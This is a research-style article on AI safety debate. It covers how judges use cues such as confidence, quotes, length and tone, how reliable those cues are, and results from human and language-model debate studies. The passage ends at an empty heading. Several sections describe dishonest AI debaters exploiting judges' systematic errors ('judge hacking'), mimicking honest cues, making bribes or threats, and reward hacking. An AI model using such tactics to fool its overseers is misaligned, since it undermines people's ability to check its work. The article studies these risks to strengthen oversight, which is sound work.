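# The Cues Judges Use to Pick a Winner in AI Debates, and How Reliable They Are

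## How debates are judged and what counts as a cue

AI safety debate is a method of supervising AI systems in which two debaters argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge, who knows less than either of them, picks an answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, proposed it as a way to train systems whose work people cannot check. The judge may be a person or a language model. The debater arguing for the correct answer is called the honest debater, and the opponent is called the dishonest one.

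Much of AI training depends on people rating what a system produces. This works when people can recognise a good result, even one they could not have produced, such as a simulated robot's backflip. It fails when a bad answer looks as good as a good one, because the ratings then reward answers for looking good. A second system could point out flaws in the answer, but the alleged flaws may be false or too subtle to assess, so they need a reply too. Debate continues this exchange until it reaches a point the judge can settle.

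Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge considers only the line of argument that the debaters think decisive, not every possible destination. The scheme assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, a claim that Irving and colleagues leave to experiment.

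They also give a mathematical analogy. Let H be a judge who can quickly check a simple statement about a question q. With a single expert, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts", where x is the expert's proof. Adding an opponent extends this to "there is an x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) accepts". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play settles every problem in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go. A novice can likewise tell which of two Go champions won by counting the final score, without understanding the moves.

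In this ideal, the judge checks one small thing at the end, and the debaters' manner is irrelevant. In most later experiments, the judge instead reads the whole transcript and forms an overall view, so manner can matter. Irving and colleagues had already worried that people favour arguments for what they believe anyway, and that a judge might still trust a debater's moving point after the opponent had shown another of that debater's points to be misleading. Jan Leike and colleagues, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), asked whether people could judge accurately if the debaters were better than the judges at persuasion and deception.

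### The hidden-story experiment

Testing debate requires debaters who are more capable than the judge, and in 2018 few AI systems were better than people at anything that could be argued in words. Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see, so that greater knowledge stands in for better thinking. This information is usually a short story.

The questions come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). The team hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, to read texts of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and write multiple-choice questions with four options each. Five other people then tried each question, with 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more to answer. If most of them failed while readers without a time limit agreed on the right answer, the question entered the HARD subset, which holds 3,360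 of the 6,737 questions. Across the whole dataset, choosing the option that shares the most words with the text gives 26.6% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, turned these questions into debates between people, most of them from New York University's debate team. They used HARD questions about old science-fiction stories, which a judge could hardly answer from general knowledge. For each question, they kept only the correct answer and the wrong answer that readers had found most tempting.

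1. The judge reads the question and both answers, but not the story, and states a probability for each answer.
2. The platform assigns the answers to the debaters at random. Both have the full story, and they write their opening speeches without seeing each other's.
3. Each speech may run to 750 characters, of which up to 250 may be quotes. The software highlights a quote in yellow once it has confirmed that the words come straight from the story. One round can reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story.
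4. The judge comments, asks questions and updates the probabilities, then either ends the debate or pays a small penalty for another round, in which the debaters speak in turn.

The judge's score is log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Before the penalty for continuing, a 50% verdict scores −1, 90% on the correct answer scores about −0.15, and 99% on the wrong answer scores about −6.6. Judges therefore score best, on average, by reporting what they believe. Each debater's score is the logarithm of the final probability the judge assigns to that debater's answer, with no penalty for length.

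One debate was about why Pashkov, a Russian agent, sells small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer was that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats, and the wrong answer was that he wanted them to trouble the Americans. The judge initially gave the correct answer a 50% chance, then lowered it to 30% after the opening speeches, complaining that the honest debater had shown no evidence about arms. That debater had in fact quoted a line about a cache of small arms. The judge admitted the mistake a round later and moved to 60%. The honest debater then quoted a passage in which Pashkov plants an invoice lifted from the Cubans in a stolen car. The judge finished at 99%, noting that this evidence came later in the story and that the opponent had not contested it.

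Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran the same design with language models as debaters. Their debates last three rounds, and in each round both sides write speeches of at most 150 words simultaneously. Software tags every quote as verified or unverified, and judges are told to trust only the verified ones. Human judges express their verdict as a confidence between 5% and 95%. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also uses the hidden story, and has its models argue for the right answer exactly half the time.

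In the original proposal, debaters choose their own answers and may even agree. Assigning the sides instead helps researchers study judges, because every debate then has one honest and one dishonest debater. The researchers know which is which, so they can compare how the two argue.

Debate is compared with consultancy, in which a single expert, the consultant, argues for one of the two answers, which is wrong half the time. The judge still sees both answers and may question the consultant, but nobody argues back. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's limits to 1,500 characters and 500 characters of quotes, to match the amount of material in a round of debate. They intended consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, where a single system answers and a person who cannot check the answer decides whether it sounds right. In their study, which used human experts,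 judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. In Khan and colleagues' study, which used model experts, human judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies.

### Six cues

A cue is something a judge can notice about how a debater argues, without having to check whether the argument is true. Six cues recur in research on debate and on related subjects such as testimony. Suppose the debaters disagree about whether a starship's captain turned back to rescue her engineer or to avoid a patrol.

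- Confidence, or how sure the debater sounds: "She went back for the engineer, and there is no other way to read it."
- Specificity, or how much exact detail a speech contains: "She turned at the third moon, eleven minutes after his radio died."
- Number of quotes: one speech has four highlighted passages and the other has one.
- Length: one debater fills all 750 characters and the other stops at 200.
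- Willingness to concede: "My opponent is right that a patrol was near, though it had already passed."
- Tone, or the courtesy, warmth or hostility of a speech: "I'm sorry, but that reading is a joke."

Experimenters sometimes remove other cues. In Michael and colleagues' debates, the dishonest debater often took longer to write. Judges could have done well from this delay alone, so the platform withheld both speeches until both were ready.

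The border between cue and content is not sharp, and a judge can use quotes as either. A judge who counts the yellow passages in a speech is relying on a cue, while one who reads them and asks whether they support the claim beside them is judging content. The software verifies only that the quoted words appear in the story, so a debater can still quote an irrelevant passage or stop just before a sentence that undermines the case. Michael and colleagues' judges drew up advice for debates against GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, that mixes cue and content. They warned each other to watch for speeches with very few quotes, which anyone can spot at a glance, and for quotes unrelated to the argument around them, which take reading to detect.

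Specificity and concession also mix cues with substance. An exact detail gives the opponent something to attack, so it has been partly tested if it goes two rounds without being refuted. A concession is a gesture, but it also changes the argument by removing a point from dispute. One rough way to separate cues from substance is to imagine the same speech with its facts replaced by false ones of the same form, and attribute whatever impression remains to cues.

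### Cue use and cue validity

Whether judges rely on a cue such as confidence is a separate question from whether they are right to. Psychologists distinguish the two with the lens model. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) traces the model to Egon Brunswik and, before him, to his colleague Fritz Heider. In the model, a person wants to know something they cannot observe directly, such as tomorrow's weather or a patient's intelligence, but they can observe cues that are imperfect signs of it. The cues stand between the person and the fact as a lens stands between an eye and an object.

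In the lens model, the lines between the fact and the cues represent how well each cue predicts the fact (cue validity). The lines between the cues and the person's judgment represent how strongly each cue influences that judgment (cue use). Researchers usually measure both as correlations from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. In a debate, the hidden fact is which debater is honest, and the judgment is the judge's verdict.

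In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) applied the model to people judging whether a speaker is lying. An earlier review had found that liars gave somewhat fewer details, with a correlation of −.20 between lying and the number of details in a statement. Hartwig and Bond found a correlation of −.37 between details and judgments of lying, so judges used the cue in the right direction. The stronger correlation does not by itself show that they relied on it too much. If all the available cues together predict lying only moderately, even a judge who weighs them perfectly will give verdicts that correlate more strongly with each valid cue than actual lying does.

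The two properties can combine in four ways. The debates in this table are imaginary.

| Cue | Effect on judge accuracy | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Used and valid | Raises it | Judges favour the more detailed speech, and honest debaters give more detail |
| Used but not valid | Lowers it by adding noise | Judges favour the surer debater, and both sides sound equally sure |
| Valid but ignored | Forgoes a possible gain | Honest debaters concede more small points, and judges give this no weight |
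| Neither | None | Courtesy is equally common on both sides, and judges disregard it |

Real cues fall between these cases. A judge can also read a valid cue backwards, which is worse than any of them, for instance by taking an honest debater's concession as a sign of a losing case. A cue's validity also depends on who is debating. Using few quotes may be a sign that a weak model is arguing for a falsehood, but may not help a judge identify a skilled human liar.

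Cue use is hard to measure because people are poor at reporting which cues they rely on. In a survey of 58 countries that Hartwig and Bond cite, averted gaze was the most commonly reported sign of lying in 51, though it is not a valid sign. But when Hartwig and Bond looked at actual judgments, eye contact was only weakly related to them (−.15). Similarly, a debate judge's written reasons for a verdict are better evidence of what the judge believes about cues than of what influenced the verdict.

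Cues also tend to occur together. A longer speech has room for more quotes and detail, so a judge who seems to favour quotes may be favouring length. Khan and colleagues imposed their word limits partly so that they could tell whether a new method produced better arguments or just longer ones.

The lens model also yields an equation for accuracy. In the version that Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, use, it comes to roughly

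accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ

Here accuracy is the correlation between judgments and the truth. Rₑ is how well all the cues together predict the truth, Rₛ is how consistently the judge applies them, and G is how closely the judge's weighting matches the right one. The equation omits a further term, for knowledge that a linear model misses, because it is usually small. If Rₑ is .40, a judge who has only the cues can reach an accuracy of at most .40. With G at .90 and Rₛ at .80, accuracy drops to about .29. Poor verdicts can thus come from a judge who weighs cues badly or from cues that carry little information, and teaching judges better weights helps only in the first case. For lie detection, Hartwig and Bond attribute most of the inaccuracy to weak cues.

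### Why a judge would use cues at all

Judges in these experiments have good reason to consider how the debaters argue. They cannot read the story themselves, and in Michael and colleagues' human debates the speakers revealed only 3.5% of it on average. Each further round also lowers the judge's score. When two quotes seem to conflict and the judge cannot read the text between them, a cue that favours the honest side even 60% of the time is useful information.

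People also seem able to learn which cues deserve attention. In *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness* (Forsgren, Mandl and Karreskog Rehbinder, 2025), about 900 participants chose repeatedly among three shapes, each worth its area minus its price. The screen showed everything they needed to find the best shape. The experimenters also planted a cue, such as a preselected option, and varied between participants how often it marked the best choice. They didn't tell participants about the cue, but participants still followed it in proportion to how well it had predicted the best option so far.

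Those participants saw the value of every option after each choice, but debate judges rarely get that kind of feedback. Michael and colleagues showed their judges the correct answer after each debate to help them improve, while Khan and colleagues withheld it after the initial training. A judge supervising an AI system on a question that nobody else can answer would have no correct answer to learn from, and would have to learn which cues to trust elsewhere, such as from ordinary conversation or debates on easier questions.

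## When a cue separates honest from dishonest debaters, in theory

A cue helps a judge only if honest debaters show it more often than dishonest ones. Suppose an honest debater shows a cue, such as using three or more quotes in a speech, with probability h, and a dishonest debater independently shows it with probability d. The judge considers only this cue, picks the side that shows it if only one does, and tosses a coin otherwise.

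The honest side alone shows the cue with probability h(1 − d), and the judge is then right. The two sides match with probability hd + (1 − h)(1 − d), and the judge is then right half the time. Adding h(1 − d) to half of hd + (1 − h)(1 − d) gives

judge accuracy = 1/2 + (h − d)/2

With h at 0.8 and d at 0.5, the judge is right 65% of the time. A dishonest debater can lower that figure by producing the cue more often, without improving its case. The table shows the effect of this mimicry with h held at 0.8.

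| d | Honest side alone shows the cue | Dishonest side alone shows it | Sides match | Judge accuracy | Chance that a side alone showing the cue is honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 10% | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 16% | 16% | 68% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 18% | 74% | 45% | 31% |

The last column is the posterior probability, h(1 − d) divided by h(1 − d) + d(1 − h), for a judge who starts with no preference between the sides. It falls much further than accuracy does, because coin tosses settle most debates once the cue is common. A rise in d therefore does the most harm to a judge who reports a confidence. Under the logarithmic score that Michael and colleagues gave their judges, a judge who reports 80% for the only side showing the cue averages about −0.72 in such debates when d is 0.5. If d rises to 0.9 and the judge doesn't notice, the average drops to about −1.71, well below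 the −1 for reporting 50% every time. A judge who did notice could vote against the cue and be right in 55% of all debates.

Independence is a doubtful assumption, since a story full of quotable lines helps both sides. The accuracy formula holds without it, because accuracy depends on how much more often the honest side alone shows the cue than the dishonest side alone does, and that difference is always h − d. The posterior, however, depends on independence. For example, if h is 0.8, d is 0.5 and the dishonest side shows the cue only when the honest side does too, then a side that alone shows it is certain to be honest, but accuracy is still 65%.

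### Cues that cost a liar more

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence studied a similar problem in hiring. He asked why employers should trust a qualification that weak applicants could also obtain. Suppose some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2, and an employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y units of education and 1 to everyone else. Each unit of education costs a weaker worker 1 and a stronger worker one half. A weaker worker who meets the requirement nets 2 − y, which is less than the 1 available without education if y is above 1. A stronger worker nets 2 − y/2, which is more than 1 if y is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, even if the education teaches nothing. If education cost both groups the same, no requirement would separate them.

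In a debate, the reward is the judge's favour rather than a wage. Both debaters gain the same from winning, so a cue that judges rely on can stay valid only if it is harder or riskier for the dishonest debater to produce.

People often find lying harder than telling the truth. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell list tone of voice, eye contact and the extra time a plausible lie takes as "tells" that could let honest people win for reasons that would not apply to an AI. In their game, two people argue over whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog. A judge could ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, which is easy for someone describing the real picture and hard for someone inventing one. Irving and Askell considered this a flaw in the experiment, since a machine might invent details just as fluently.

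Irving and colleagues proposed running both debaters on the same network weights, so that neither becomes strong enough to tell lies the other cannot refute. Two copies of one model can also adopt a warm tone, write a confident sentence or fill 750 characters equally easily. On this argument, only cues that depend on the truth can keep separating the honest debater from the dishonest one. A debater can get a quote highlighted only if the passage exists, and the story will usually contain more evidence for a true answer than for a false one. A specific claim also has to withstand rebuttal from an opponent who has read the same story.

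Irving and colleagues tested debate without words, using images of handwritten digits. Each debater named a digit, then they took turns revealing pixels to a judge, which was a small neural network. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of images if the liar had to name a digit at the start and stick to it, and on 74.4% if the liar could change its answer. Evidence that neither debater could fake therefore helped the judge, and it helped more when the liar had to commit to one claim.

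The argument above has exceptions, because copies of the same model may not find both sides equally easy to argue. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as debaters. It had to require each copy to keep to its assigned position, because developers train such models to be truthful and the two might otherwise have drifted into agreement. If the finding in the title of an earlier paper, *AI Debaters Are More Persuasive When Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro and others, 2025), holds generally, a dishonest copy argues less well. That difference helps the judge only when the model's own belief is correct, and it may not last, since a debater rewarded purely for winning has an incentive to get better at arguing what it disbelieves.

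Under a character limit, a sentence of courtesy also takes the place of a sentence of evidence, and the side with more evidence loses more by including it. If that is usually the honest side, padding could become a sign of dishonesty, and a judge who rewarded length would tend to favor the wrong debater.

A cue that is equally easy for both sides to show does not by itself push accuracy below 50%. If neither side gives anything up to show the cue and judges reward it, both copies of the debating model should learn to show it every time. The cue then carries no information, and the judge can turn to the content. Accuracy would fall to 45% only if the dishonest side showed the cue more often than the honest side. That could happen partway through training, or if honest debaters keep using their limited space for evidence. Dishonest debaters do have an incentive to mimic honest ones. Google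 DeepMind's alignment team, in a post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback), notes that convincing a language-model judge is often easier than solving the task.

Cues that depend on the truth have a weakness of their own. The wrong answers in the hidden-story debates are the ones that tempted readers most, so the text usually offers something in their favour. And an invented detail costs a liar nothing unless someone exposes it and the judge understands the exposure. Say the detail gains the dishonest side g if it stands and costs it ℓ if it falls. The opponent finds the flaw with probability r, and the judge then recognises it as a flaw with probability u. Inventing the detail pays whenever

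r × u < g / (g + ℓ)

If a debater gains as much from a successful lie as it loses from being caught, honesty is the better strategy when the chance of being caught is above 0.5. An opponent who finds nine flaws in ten cannot deter lying if the judge recognises only half of those flaws, because the chance of being caught is then 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. If the judge recognises nine in ten, the chance rises to 0.81, which is enough to make honesty the better strategy.

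The judge's part of this product can be the weak one. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, 2024) read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their best judge, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, had picked the wrong side. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error, and the losing debater had often correctly pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument.

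### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

Irving and colleagues hope that, if lying is harder than refuting a lie, two debaters who play as well as possible will both tell the truth, each in the most convincing way it can find. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, relies on a similar hope that systems rewarded for honest debating will become honest.

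Lying may be harder than telling the truth because a lie must fit the facts around it. In the picture game, Alice says truthfully that the middle of a small rectangle is a cat's green eye. Bob, who is arguing for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue to the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs a second lie that fits the first, and the argument narrows until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice can reveal.

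This account assumes, among other things, that the judge can decide the last step. Irving and colleagues think a judge can sometimes do so without understanding the terms involved. Suppose both debaters accept that free functors are left adjoints of forgetful functors, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are each unique. If Alice then denies that the free functor is unique, a judge who has never heard of a functor can still see that she is wrong. Irving and colleagues admit that this example may leave readers uneasy, since a debater might slip in a statement that only looks logical.

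The judge must also be willing to give up a prior belief, since the honest side may rely on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not. The judge's view must also settle before the debate ends. If each new speech still reverses it, the verdict depends on when the debate stops. The second condition is easy to measure by asking for the judge's opinion after every speech. Irving and colleagues regard an honest admission of ignorance as an acceptable failure and a successful lie as a potentially disastrous one.

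Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. A judge who will drop a bias once someone points it out could reach better verdicts with debate than alone. But a judge who welcomes anything that confirms a bias would reward debaters for feeding it, and the best strategy could then be quite malicious. Debate would therefore work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail below it. They call this threshold an intuition and do not know which side of it people are on. They also warn that honest wins among unpractised debaters prove little, because better debaters might learn to lie successfully.

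Irving and Askell's informal trials show how a judge can fail without any obvious prejudice. In a debate about theoretical computer science, even the layperson who had been present throughout picked the liar, because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater could not see what the judge was thinking and never corrected the misunderstanding. Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions in the next debate. They also hope that training and selection can produce "superjudges", comparable to the amateur forecasters who outpredicted many professionals over several years.

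Even a perfect judge is not enough if the opponent cannot find the flaw. In the obfuscated arguments problem, a debater builds a long false argument with little effort, and an equally capable opponent cannot work out which step is wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that bears on specificity. Alice claims that most papers in a field support some assumption, and lists two thirds of them as supporting it. If she is wrong about the majority, at least one sixth of all the papers are wrongly listed. These make up at least a quarter of her list, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one entry at random. But if she lists 50 supporting papers out of 99, a single false entry may be enough to overturn her conclusion, and a random check might catch it only one time in 50.

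Their protocol lets Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors in its parts. Otherwise he picks one part, and the debate continues there until a human can judge what remains. If Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false part at each level, his chance of catching a lie three levels down is at least 1 in 64, and repeating the debate raises it. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is then each side's best strategy whatever the other does. So a speech full of precise details can be easy or nearly impossible to check, depending on whether its conclusion would still hold if one of them were false. The proof doesn't cover a judge who misjudges the final part, because it takes human judgement as given.

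### Errors that debaters can find

Geoffrey Irving takes up that gap in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), written at the UK AI Security Institute. Random errors matter little because a protocol can average them out by asking the judge several times, but systematic errors recur each time the same question is asked. Irving assumes the judge is wrong on at most an unknown subset of questions, making up a fraction ε of the total, and asks what a debate protocol could still guarantee.

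A judge may be wrong on only 1% of the questions people normally ask, but debaters choose which questions the judge ends up deciding, and they may steer towards that 1%. As a rough illustration, suppose a dishonest debater can choose among 50 lines of argument, each ending in a different question, and the judge's errors fall among those questions at random. The chance that at least one line ends in an error is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. With 300 lines, it is about 95%. An honest opponent will try to steer away from these errors, but a low error rate on ordinary questions doesn't guarantee a low error rate in debates.

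The digit experiment shows such steering on a small scale. When Irving and colleagues showed their judge random pixels, its errors were spread fairly evenly across the digits. In debates, successful lies tended to claim that the digit was an 8 or a 9, and it was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect the cause was a rule that debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest side could not disprove an 8 by showing a dark gap where a stroke should be.

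A judge's preference for a cue is a systematic error of the same kind. If a judge slightly overrates confident speeches, the effect may be too small to notice among ordinary speakers, whose confidence varies for many reasons. But debaters whose reward depends on the verdict will look for this bias. Judge hacking means winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) also considers bribes and threats, which a debater need not be able to carry out as long as the judge believes it can.

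Irving's partial remedy requires Alice, the debater defending a claim, to allow for the judge's errors. Her opponent, Bob, may replace the judge's answers to up to a fraction ε of the questions with his own. Alice can then win only with an argument that would survive that many errors anywhere. The protocol freezes a copy of Bob beforehand and uses it to choose which answers to reject, so that Bob can't tailor his choices to each turn of the debate.

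A reader of the post objected that nobody can measure ε on questions whose answers nobody knows. The same reader imagined a debate about whether a particular program ever halts, with a judge who is never wrong about whether programs halt. Only a tiny fraction of questions about programs bear on that one, so Bob could strike out every question that mattered, and Alice would lose even when she was right. One reply suggested raising ε until the system stopped being useful and then lowering it slightly, which would set ε by practicality rather than safety.

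According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues that researchers should test judges on the worst claims debaters can steer towards, as well as measuring average accuracy. It suggests diverse juries as a defence, though *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) finds that language-model judges tend to make the same mistakes.

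### Ruling on the answer or on a rule

In the hidden-story experiments, judges report which answer they think is right. This is a natural way to measure judge accuracy but can be a poor way to train debaters. Suppose the debate is about the sum of a long list of numbers, and the judge can add only two at a time. One debater says 117 without support, and the other says 109, with 60 from the first half of the list and 49 from the second. The judge can check that 60 and 49 make 109, but not that either half is right. A judge who trusts neither debater has little reason to prefer the one who showed some working. A judge who has learned that the first speaker is usually honest may ignore the opponent's objections, which leaves the first speaker no incentive to stay honest. Catching one side in a false statement may not change the verdict, because it does not show that the other side's answer is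 correct.

Alternatively, the judge can commit in advance to a rule about conduct. Michael and colleagues describe one from the 2018 proposal, under which the judge automatically votes against any debater caught in a lie. In the inequality above, this makes the loss from exposure, ℓ, as large as the loss of the whole debate. If ℓ is nine times g, lying stops being worthwhile once the chance of exposure and recognition passes 10%, compared with 50% when ℓ equals g. Michael and colleagues left the rule out of their own debates, partly because a judge cannot always tell whether a debater has lied.

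The rule also rewards saying little. The debater who answered 117 has made one claim that the judge cannot check, while the one who broke the sum into halves has given the opponent more to attack. An honest debater therefore takes a risk by being specific. Counting every unanswered claim as true does not help either, because whoever spoke last would win.

A more workable rule narrows the debate to the claim being challenged. If the second debater disputes the claim that the first half of the list adds up to 60, the rest of the debate is about that half alone, and the verdict on it decides the whole debate, so the judge never has to add up the full list. The judge assumes that a debater could have defended any unchallenged claim in the remaining rounds, and a debater who supports an answer beats one who does not. But this assumption is justified only if the opponent would have challenged a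 false claim, which is unlikely early in training, when the debaters are still poor at finding flaws.

Rules of this sort can also make it risky to use an easily faked cue, such as sounding certain. When a case rests on several weak pieces of evidence, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, and that an opponent be allowed to attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated it. Sounding certain then exposes a debater to attack, and the risk is greatest for the side with the weakest points.

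Some language-model judges already have written rules in their instructions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* instructs its judge to ignore persuasive language and to mark a mathematical solution wrong if it relies on an advanced result without proving it. The second rule removes the benefit of citing an impressive but nonexistent theorem, though the judge still decides what counts as advanced.

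A badly chosen rule can introduce new errors. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal told a judge to construct its own counterexample when assessing computer code. In one case, the program had passed all ten of its tests, and both debaters had correctly described how it worked. The judge still ruled it wrong, citing a bug that the preceding line of code made impossible and two contradictory traces of the program's output.

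## What judges relied on in debates between people

Michael and colleagues collected the fullest record of people judging debates between people. Nineteen participants debated and judged between February and August 2023: twelve undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six members of the research team, and a master's student with six years' experience in Jewish legal argument. They completed 154 debates and 96 consultancies among themselves, and judged another 163 sessions in which GPT-4 argued.

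Judges were right in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies. Their accuracy in debates was fairly close to the ceiling, which was about 92.5% because the debaters, who had read the stories, thought some of the official answers disputable or plainly wrong. The two best judges made no mistakes in the 36 debates they judged between them. But judges were overconfident when they felt most certain, and were right 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure. Carro and colleagues, who used different questions and had language models debate, found that human judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% after it.

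### Why judges picked the wrong side

Members of Michael's team read every debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict and tagged the causes. One session could have several tags. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, which fit totals of 24 wrong debates and 25 wrong consultancies.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debates (of 24) | Consultancies (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
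| Honest side failed to present important evidence | 11 (46%) | 5 (20%) |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 9 (38%) | 5 (20%) |
| Dishonest side played to a mistaken intuition | 7 (29%) | 6 (24%) |
| Judge stopped after one round | 6 (25%) | 2 (8%) |
| Honest side did not respond to its opponent | 5 (21%) | 0 |
| Judge went by superficial behaviour thought typical of honest debaters | 3 (13%) | 2 (8%) |
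| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) |
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | n/a | 13 (52%) |

The debaters' manner explains few of these errors. The team linked three wrong verdicts in debates to superficial behaviour and two to rhetoric, so at most five of the 154 debates went wrong for such reasons. Inattentive judges and honest debaters who wasted good evidence caused more of the errors. The percentages are rough because there are so few cases, and three in 24 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 3% to 32%.

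The tags also cover only wrong verdicts, so they do not show how often the same cues led judges to the right answer. If judges relied on superficial behaviour in 30 debates, three errors would mean they were right in 27, or 90%, which is better than their average. If they relied on it in only six debates, three errors would mean they were right half the time, no better than guessing.

Some cue use may be hidden under other tags. A judge who misses a clear argument still has to decide on some basis, and the inattention tag does not record it.

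### Five debates chosen at random

Michael and colleagues published transcripts of five randomly sampled debates between people. The judges were right in four of them, and those four transcripts show some of what the judges relied on.

In a debate about who owned an asteroid, both debaters sounded equally certain, so their confidence could not help the judge choose. The honest debater declared the debate over because the story stated the answer verbatim, while the dishonest one called the opposite answer "abundantly clear". The direct quote persuaded the judge, who pointed out that the dishonest debater had offered no evidence of the purchase that answer required, and eventually gave the honest side 99%.

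In another debate, about a people called the Uxen, the judge had already put 75% on the right answer when the dishonest debater stopped arguing and wrote, with emojis, that getting the judge's vote would make them happy. The judge then went up to 99% and complained that the emojis were annoying even if their author was the honest one. Tone and substance both favoured the right answer, so it is impossible to tell from the transcript how much the tone contributed.

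The wrong verdict came in a debate about the title of a story called "Jupiter's Joke". The honest debater had said that some emeralds were already on Jupiter, and the opponent produced a quote placing them on Mars. The honest debater admitted to having read too quickly and argued that the emeralds' location didn't affect the answer. The judge called the mistake a lie and asked for an explanation. The honest debater admitted the mistake again, and the judge gave the right answer only a 10% chance. The judge wrote that the lying alone was reason enough, but also found the other side's account of the story more reasonable. The judge did not penalize the dishonest debater for conceding that the story contained no direct evidence of the plot their answer described.

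In the other two debates, the judges gave substantive reasons. One thought a prisoner was unlikely to feel excited about being in a cell. The other thought that even the dishonest side's arguments supported the right answer.

The researchers had not told judges to punish lies heavily, but the judges usually did so anyway. This can hurt an honest debater who makes a mistake or lies. In one debate that Michael and colleagues highlighted, the honest debater deliberately misrepresented who had killed a character, and the opponent objected. The judge's probability for the right answer dropped from 33% to 1%. A round earlier, the judge had thought that the honest side looked better on the evidence, but suspected that this was only because it spoke second, and tried to correct for that.

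### One question before two judges

In one debate, the judge had to decide why Pashkov sold arms to the Cubans in the story "The Cool War". From round to round, the judge's probability for the right answer, that Pashkov wanted scapegoats, fell from 50% to 30%, then rose to 60% and finally to 99%.

The honest debater opened by complaining that the story was confusing, then quoted a report of the Cubans' arrest and their claim that a fat little Russian had framed them. The dishonest debater's quote was much more direct. In it, Pashkov tells the Cubans that his side favours "any disturbance close to the United States", which nearly restates the wrong answer. But the judge's stated reason for dropping to 30% was the mistaken belief that the honest side had not mentioned arms, an omission the judge found "a little sketchy".

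The honest debater asked whether the judge was serious and pointed to the words about small arms. The rest of the speech answered the judge's questions, explaining that Pashkov needed an ambulance to switch places with an American colonel and that he describes himself elsewhere as short and fat. The judge moved to 60%, so if the honest debater's irritation did any harm, the correction outweighed it.

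The judge then told the honest debater that evidence that the arms sale was part of a plan to frame the Cubans would win the debate. The passage about the planted invoice provided that evidence. The dishonest debater spent the final speech on a long quotation that the judge had requested twice, and ran out of space before finishing it. The judge put 99% on the honest debater's answer, guessing that the framing was the story's final twist.

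The judge's other two reasons are partly cues. One was that the honest side's evidence came later in the story. The judge could see this because the platform listed quotes in story order, and a late passage in a spy story is more likely to reveal the truth. The other was that the opponent had not contested that evidence. That was a weaker sign than it seemed, because the opponent had used the speech to do what the judge asked.

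A different judge considered the same question in a consultancy, with one person arguing for the wrong answer. The consultant made eleven speeches full of quotes, including the first and last passages of the story. The consultant never quoted the sentence about the planted invoice, though one quote began fewer than 30 words after it. When the judge asked for the best evidence on the other side, the consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest and called it a tough sell, and the judge moved from 50% to 30% for the right answer. The judge finished at 40% and noted that the consultant might be hiding evidence.

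### Quotes, helpfulness and delay

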